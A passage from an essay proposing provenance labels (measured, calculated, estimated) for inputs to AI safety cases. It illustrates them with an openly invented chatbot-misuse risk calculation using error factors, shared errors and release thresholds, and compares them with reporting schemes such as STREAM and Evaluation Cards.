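The trial and the survey don't contradict each other. The experts estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic, which also depends on how many people want to cause one, what materials they can get and whether anyone stops them. Hong and colleagues observed only whether novices could do certain laboratory tasks. The experts' higher figure was also conditional on hypothetical abilities, while the trial tested models from mid-2025. Current models have long since overtaken those, so the trial's result is only an estimate for a model released today.

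A trial can still test how reliable experts' judgement is. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions from their risk models before the results of cybersecurity trials are known. Biologists could do the same by predicting how much a current model will help novices in the next laboratory trial. Their errors would show whether they tend to overrate or underrate AI's help with the one step towards an epidemic that can be observed, but not how likely an epidemic is.

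## A labelling scheme for an AI safety case

Readers of SaferAI's estimates of cyberattack losses have to work through the method step by step to find which parts are measured and which rest on judgement. A developer could show this in a table of inputs instead. No standard prescribes such a table for AI, so the scheme described here combines existing methods. It takes its three labels from spacecraft engineering and pollution reporting, the idea of considering each input's share of the uncertainty from NUSAP, and the separate entry for the step from test to claim from Assurance 2.0. Nobody has tried the parts together, and the figures in the worked example are invented.

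### An entry for each input

The chatbot's original risk figure, 20 attackers a year times a filter failure rate of 0.5%, left two assumptions out of the sum: that each attacker tries once and that real requests resemble the staff's. Both should be inputs with values of their own. Suppose the developer works out from its records that an attacker sends about 5 dangerous requests. The security expert thinks these get through twice as often as the staff's, because attackers put more work into disguising them. The calculation becomes

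20 attackers × 5 requests × 0.5% × 2 = 1 successful request a year

which is ten times the original answer. Staff have also run a larger test, in which 82 of 16,400 requests got through. That is still 0.5%, but with a narrower range.

Each input gets an entry with the same fields. These are the entries for the filter test and for the step from the test to real attackers:

| Field | Filter's failure rate | Attackers' success compared with staff's |
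|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5% | 2 times |
| Label | Measured | Estimated |
| What exactly was observed | 82 of 16,400 dangerous requests written by staff got an answer | Nothing; one security expert's judgement |
| Model version and date | Chatbot 3.1 with filter 7, May 2026 | The same |
| 90% range | 1.2 times either way | 5 times either way |
| What the range covers | Chance variation in the test | Doubt about attackers' skill |
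| Inputs it shares with others | None | Same expert as the number of attackers |
| Out of date when | Anyone changes the chatbot or the filter | A new way of evading filters becomes public |

The most important field records exactly what was observed, because an input can be labelled "measured" only if the author can name an observation. The field should include the test conditions, especially which safeguards were on. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that a result describes the model alone if the safeguards were off, and the model plus the surrounding system if they were on. Readers who see only the result with safeguards may credit the model with safety that comes from the safeguards.

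The note on coverage is needed because a correct range can still leave out an important error. The filter's range of 1.2 covers only chance variation in the test. It would hardly change if the staff who checked the answers had marked a tenth of the dangerous ones as harmless.

Authors should also write down in advance what would make an input out of date. Then, when the developer updates the filter, anyone who knows about the update can change the label on the 0.5% to "estimated" without reopening the argument.

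An input with no label should count as estimated. In experiments, readers responded better to evidence with no quality label than to evidence marked as weak, so authors could otherwise benefit from leaving weak inputs unlabelled.

#### From the test to the claim

A measured proxy needs a second input with its own label, which here is the expert's factor of 2. Metrologists already work this way. NIST's *Law of Propagation of Uncertainty* includes corrections and correction factors among the inputs to a result, along with measured quantities.

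Staff can't determine the factor by testing more of their own requests. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its alternatives, as well as support the claim. The staff's test can't distinguish them here, because it would have given 0.5% even if attackers' requests got through ten times as often as the staff's.

The separate entry also helps answer the objection that "measured" invites undue trust. A reader would have to overlook the entry beside the measured 0.5%, "2 times, estimated, one expert's judgement", to take 0.5% as the rate for attackers. Hurried readers may still miss that entry, which is a reason to print the two together and never quote the measured one alone in a summary.

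### What current schemes mean by provenance

AI evaluators have several reporting schemes of their own, and one of the largest uses "provenance" in a different sense. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform from the EvalEval Coalition that gathers published test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and shows what is missing from each result. The platform's provenance tag records whether the model's developer, a third party or the two together reported a score. Whoever submitted the result supplies this information.

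Evaluation Cards, the platform's guide for policymakers, classifies results by who ran the evaluation. In its example, 31% of a flagship model's results came from the developer and 69% from third parties. This information is useful but doesn't replace the label of estimated, calculated or measured, so a safety case should record both, in separate fields with different names.

How far to trust a test's range depends partly on who ran the test. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps will be due to different test settings, but readers usually can't check, because 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test. A range that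 covers only chance variation in one organisation's test is therefore likely to be too narrow to predict what another organisation would find.

The scheme closest to the entries above is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for what a report should include, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and the results that would have contradicted the conclusion. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the criteria with three developers' reports from the spring of 2025, before STREAM existed.

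STREAM has no field for whether a value was measured, calculated or estimated, and none for inputs that several results share. It covers the step from test to claim, but only in prose. For full credit, a report must briefly justify the test as a measure of the dangerous ability and mention any major limits. In the model answer, an invented developer admits that its virology questions don't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons, but considers the test "still informative". A reader can't use that phrase in a calculation. If the developer had instead given a factor of 2 with a range of 5, the guess might be poor, but a reviewer could dispute it and work out how much it affects the result.

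McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can satisfy it even if its tests are badly flawed. Provenance labels have the same limit, because an input can be correctly labelled as measured even if the measurement was badly flawed.

### A risk figure from four inputs

The chatbot's four inputs have very different ranges. A range of "5 times either way" runs from a fifth of the value to five times it. NASA's risk analysts call the multiplier, here 5, the error factor (Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). They use it for 90% ranges of log-normal quantities, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution. Log-normal distributions suit quantities that can't be negative and may be many times higher or lower than expected.

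When inputs multiply, their logarithms add. If their errors are independent, the variances of the logarithms also add, and the variances are proportional to the squared logarithms of the error factors. For error factors k₁ to k₄, the error factor K of the product is given by

(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)² + (ln k₄)²

Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, notes that a desk calculator is enough for this kind of problem.

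| Input | Value | Label | Error factor | Squared logarithm | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's failure rate | 0.5% | Measured | 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
| Requests per attacker | 5 | Calculated | 2 | 0.48 | 5.7% |
| Attackers' success compared with staff's | 2 | Estimated | 5 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| Attackers a year | 20 | Estimated | 10 | 5.30 | 63.1% |
| Successful requests a year | 1 | | 18 | 8.41 | 100% |

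The square root of 8.41 is 2.90, the natural logarithm of about 18.2, which is the error factor for the total. The 90% range therefore runs from one successful request every 18 years to 18 a year. The two estimates account for 94% of the variance, so testing the filter on a million more requests would cut the error factor only from 18.2 to 18.1.

Each value in the table is a median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below. Britton and colleagues recommend medians as the default because analysts who treat the value as an average and then widen the range get a misleading result. In their example, a part has an average failure rate of 50 per million hours. Its median rate is 40 with an error factor of 3, but only 20 with an error factor of 9. An author using averages could therefore make a risk look smaller by stating a wider range.

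Using medians also has a drawback, which is that they can understate expected harm. The chatbot's distribution has a median of 1 successful request a year but an average of 4.7, because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones. A developer that defines risk as expected harm, as Anthropic did for misalignment in its August report, should use the average.

#### If the estimates share an error

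The calculation assumes independent errors, but the same expert supplied both estimates. An expert who underrates attackers in general will probably underestimate both how many there are and how skilled they are. If a single error drives both estimates, we must add the logarithms of their error factors before squaring, which gives (1.61 + 2.30)², or 15.3, instead of 7.9. The error factor of the total then rises from 18 to 53. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, it would be about 32.

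Shared errors can also cancel. If the expert counts clumsy amateurs as serious attackers, the estimated number of attackers goes up but their estimated average skill goes down. If the two errors always offset each other, the error factor would be only 2.7. Authors therefore need to record both that two inputs are linked and whether their errors compound or cancel.

A second expert would help only if the two had different information. Barrett and colleagues explain that the more new evidence differs from the existing evidence, the more weight it adds to a claim. Two experts who had read the same threat report would add less weight than one expert and a set of police records.

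#### The objection from ranges

Nothing in this arithmetic used the labels, just as a defender of the GUM would expect.

Suppose, however, that the expert becomes more confident without learning anything and cuts the error factor for the number of attackers from 10 to 1.5. The error factor of the total falls to 6.1. If the developer instead measures the number of attackers to within a factor of 1.2, the error factor of the total falls to 5.9. Readers who see only the ranges can't tell which one rests on a measurement, and the expert's unsupported estimate looks almost as good.

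The label and the record behind it also help the developer decide what to do about a wide range. *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, by van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues, separates the spread of a number from the strength of the knowledge behind it. If the knowledge is strong and the spread is still wide, the quantity itself varies, and more research won't narrow the range much. If the knowledge is weak, research may help a great deal. For example, an error factor of 10 for the number of attackers could mean that the number varies between 2 and 200 from year to year, in which case the developer needs a larger safety margin. It could also mean that nobody has studied the number, in which case research may narrow the range.

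A careful analyst could put the missing information into the distributions, but would first have to find out where each value came from. For example, the analyst would need to know that Epoch AI derives some compute figures from benchmark scores.

### One label for the total

An executive who reads only the summary will see one number and perhaps one word beside it. That word has to be "calculated", which doesn't show how far the result depends on estimates. The table compares four rules that could add this information in three situations: the original case; one in which the developer has measured the number of attackers to within a factor of 1.2; and one in which the author has split the filter test into ten topics and listed each as a separate measured input.

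| Rule | Original | Attackers measured | Filter test split into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the largest contributor | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |
| Label of the weakest input | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated |
| Share of inputs that are estimates | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Share of variance from estimates | 94% | 83% | 94% |

The largest-contributor rule comes from the pollution registers, which add up tonnes. It doesn't apply directly when inputs are multiplied, because no input supplies a part of the result. Whether 0.5% or 20 is the "larger" number depends only on the units. The rule makes sense if "largest" means the largest share of the variance, but the label then doesn't reflect the other inputs. A result with 51% of its variance from a measurement would be labelled as measured even if the other 49% came from a guess.

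The weakest-input rule is the most cautious and the hardest to manipulate by rearranging a table. But a single estimate, even one accurate to within 5%, like the height of an ordinary door, would make the whole total "estimated". Nearly every AI risk figure contains at least one judgement, so nearly all of them would get the same label.

That rule would also have misdescribed one of the cases that van der Sluijs and colleagues examined, the yearly emissions of solvents and similar compounds from paint in the Netherlands. The calculation had 14 inputs, including sales statistics and several expert guesses, yet the 95% range for the total was only about 15% either side of 52,000 tonnes. On the NUSAP plot of pedigree against influence, the input that stood out was the assumed percentage of solvents in imported paint, which scored 0.3 for strength on a scale from 0 to 1, while the amount of imported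 paint scored 0.8. The government could have used this to decide which figure to check next, and the word "estimated" on the total would have been much less useful for that.

Counting inputs is the easiest rule to apply, but it is also the worst. Splitting the filter test into ten topics cuts the share of estimates from 50% to 15% without changing the risk. The EvalEval platform has a badge of this type, which shows how many of a model's results are fully documented, such as 14 of 39. The badge is a fair description of the documentation, but it would be a bad guide to a conclusion that depended mainly on one of the 25 results that aren't fully documented.

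The share of variance is the most informative of the four, and splitting the test doesn't affect it, but it depends on the ranges. When the overconfident expert cut the error factor for the number of attackers to 1.5, that input's share fell from 63% to 5%. The share for the two estimates together fell only to 84%, almost the same as when the developer did the measuring. The rule also can't divide the variance neatly between inputs with a shared error, so authors should report such inputs as a group.

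A developer could therefore describe the chatbot's total as "calculated; 94% of the variance from estimates, mainly the number of attackers". This takes about a line and shows a reviewer which input to check first. A one-word label tends to get separated from its qualifications. Samadi gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, which rated the model "medium" for persuasion. Its voice mode was low risk and its text mode had only "marginally" crossed the threshold, but the heading showed only "medium".

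### When the label has consequences

So far the labels have only informed readers. Suppose the developer adopts a rule that it will release the chatbot only if the upper end of the 90% range is below 10 successful requests a year. The original case fails, with an upper end of 18. What happens next depends on what an "estimated" label triggers:

| Consequence of "estimated" | Error factor of the total | Upper end, requests a year | Below 10? |
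|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | No |
| Wider range | 980 | 980 | No |
| Required measurement of the largest estimate | 5.9 | 5.9, if the value is still 20 | Yes |
| Bar on relying on the input | No yearly figure | No yearly figure | Not shown |

The wider range accounts for a warning from Britton and colleagues that when analysts ask experts for the 5th and 95th percentiles, the answers tend to be closer to the 25th and 75th. An expert's 90% range may therefore be closer to a 50% range. Correcting fully for this means multiplying the logarithm of the error factor by about 2.4, which raises a factor of 5 to 51, a factor of 10 to 275, and the total to about 980.

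A range from one request in 980 years to 980 requests a year is too wide to be useful for a release decision, though it may honestly reflect how little is known. Applying the same correction to every expert is also unfair to those whose ranges are already good. A better rule would base each expert's correction on their record on questions with known answers, and apply the full correction only to experts with no record. This would give experts a reason to be tested.

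Requiring a measurement is the most useful consequence, provided that the rule picks the right input. Measuring the number of attackers cuts the error factor of the total to 5.9, while measuring their relative success equally well would cut it only to 11. If the developer measured 60 attackers a year instead of 20, the central figure would rise to 3 and the upper end to about 18. The chatbot would still fail, and the developer would know that it had to improve the filter rather than the estimate.

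Measuring the number of attackers to within a factor of 1.2 would be difficult. Counts of rare events fluctuate by chance, and an analyst needs about 80 events to determine the average rate that precisely, which would take four years of records at 20 attackers a year. Staff would also count only the attackers they recognise, so the step from recognised attackers to all attackers would need its own entry. If that step had an error factor of 2, the total error factor would be 6.7 instead of 5.9. For many AI risks, a required measurement will be impossible before release, and the rule has to cover that case.

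Without the two estimates, the developer can't give a yearly figure, so a bar is the natural fallback. The developer can still multiply the 0.5% by 5 requests and state that attackers who write requests like the staff's would get an average of 0.025 answers each, correct to within a factor of about 2. This is a much smaller claim than "one a year", but the developer's own data support it. Managers would have to decide separately whether it justifies release, without a yearly figure to rely on.

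The developer might try to get round the bar by replacing each estimate with its worst plausible value. With 200 attackers and a success rate ten times the staff's, the figure is 50 successful requests a year. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how this practice builds up hidden caution, since several independent inputs are unlikely to be at their upper limits together. Each worst value here has a 5% chance of being too low, but the chance that the true total exceeds 50 is only 1.3% if the two estimates are independent. If they share one error, the chance is about 5%, and the total is no more cautious than the individual values. The entry on shared inputs shows whether they do. Worst-case values also rest on the expert's ranges, so the safety case would still depend on the barred judgement.

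#### Relabelling

Once an "estimated" label can delay a product, authors will look for ways to avoid it. The easiest way is to split one guess into two. For example, an author could replace the estimate of 20 attackers with a calculation that 4,000 people have the necessary skills and 0.5% of them will try. The result is still 20 and is now labelled "calculated", but there is no new evidence for it. Authors should therefore label the inputs at the bottom of each calculation, and apply any widening or bar to those. The chatbot's 5 requests per attacker is acceptable under this rule because the developer counted both inputs, an average of 2.5 accounts per suspended user and 2 dangerous requests per account, before multiplying them. The error factor of 2 allows for people whose accounts staff failed to connect.

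A number can also be wrongly labelled as measured when someone observes the wrong thing. For example, if the developer polls ten security experts and their median answer is 20, someone may call that number measured. The field for what was observed would then contain "ten experts' opinions", and a reviewer could quickly correct the label. This only works if a reviewer checks the field and can see the underlying records.

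McCaslin and colleagues wanted STREAM to resist superficial compliance, and two of their methods would also suit a labelling scheme. They replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two real reports with a late draft of STREAM, then clarified the wording in response to their feedback. A developer could likewise have several people separately label the same twenty inputs before any decision depends on the labels. Disagreements would show where the definitions are ambiguous.

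How tempting it is to mislabel an input depends on the consequence of the label. If estimated inputs are barred, relabelling one as "calculated" makes it fully usable. If they are instead given a wider range based on the expert's record, the author gains less by mislabelling them. A bar is still the better choice when the author has a great deal to gain and a reviewer can check the evidence, as in mining. When nobody can check, a bar mostly rewards the authors who are most willing to relabel their inputs.

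### The cost of filling it in

People who write safety documents already complain of too many forms. Reuel and colleagues observe that checklists which evaluators fill in by hand duplicate work and have not caught on in the past, so their platform extracts most of its data automatically. One of its few voluntary fields records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained or has been superseded, much like this scheme's field for when an input goes out of date. Nobody had filled it in for any of the 635 benchmarks. The platform was new, but this suggests that people may not fill in voluntary labels either.

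Software could fill in some fields of the proposed entries, such as the model version, the date and the number of test requests. The author would have to spend time working out what would make an expert's guess out of date and whether two estimates share an error. Those fields changed the answer most in the worked example.

Authors don't have to give every input the same attention. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also applied NUSAP to an energy model with about 300 variables. They first identified which variables most affected the result, then asked 19 experts to grade only 39 of them, in 18 groups. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes NUSAP as flexible enough for anything from a back-of-the-envelope sketch to group discussions of every parameter. For the chatbot, the author could give every input a label and a rough range, calculate each input's share of the variance,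 and complete the remaining fields only for the two estimates.

This shortcut can miss the inputs that most need a full entry, because an overconfidently narrow range makes an input look unimportant. To reduce this risk, a reviewer could start by giving each estimate the widest range that anyone consulted thinks plausible, and narrow it only after this first calculation.

STREAM shows that the writing need not take long. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers, found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and supply a three-page template. It is unknown whether the extra text helps readers enough to justify even that effort. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a different reporting format with a similar name, acknowledges that its usefulness still needs to be tested empirically. It recommends comparing short and detailed versions, and measuring how much effort they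 take to write and how well readers understand them. A trial of provenance labels could use the same design, with an overconfident estimate planted in a safety case to see how many reviewers find it.
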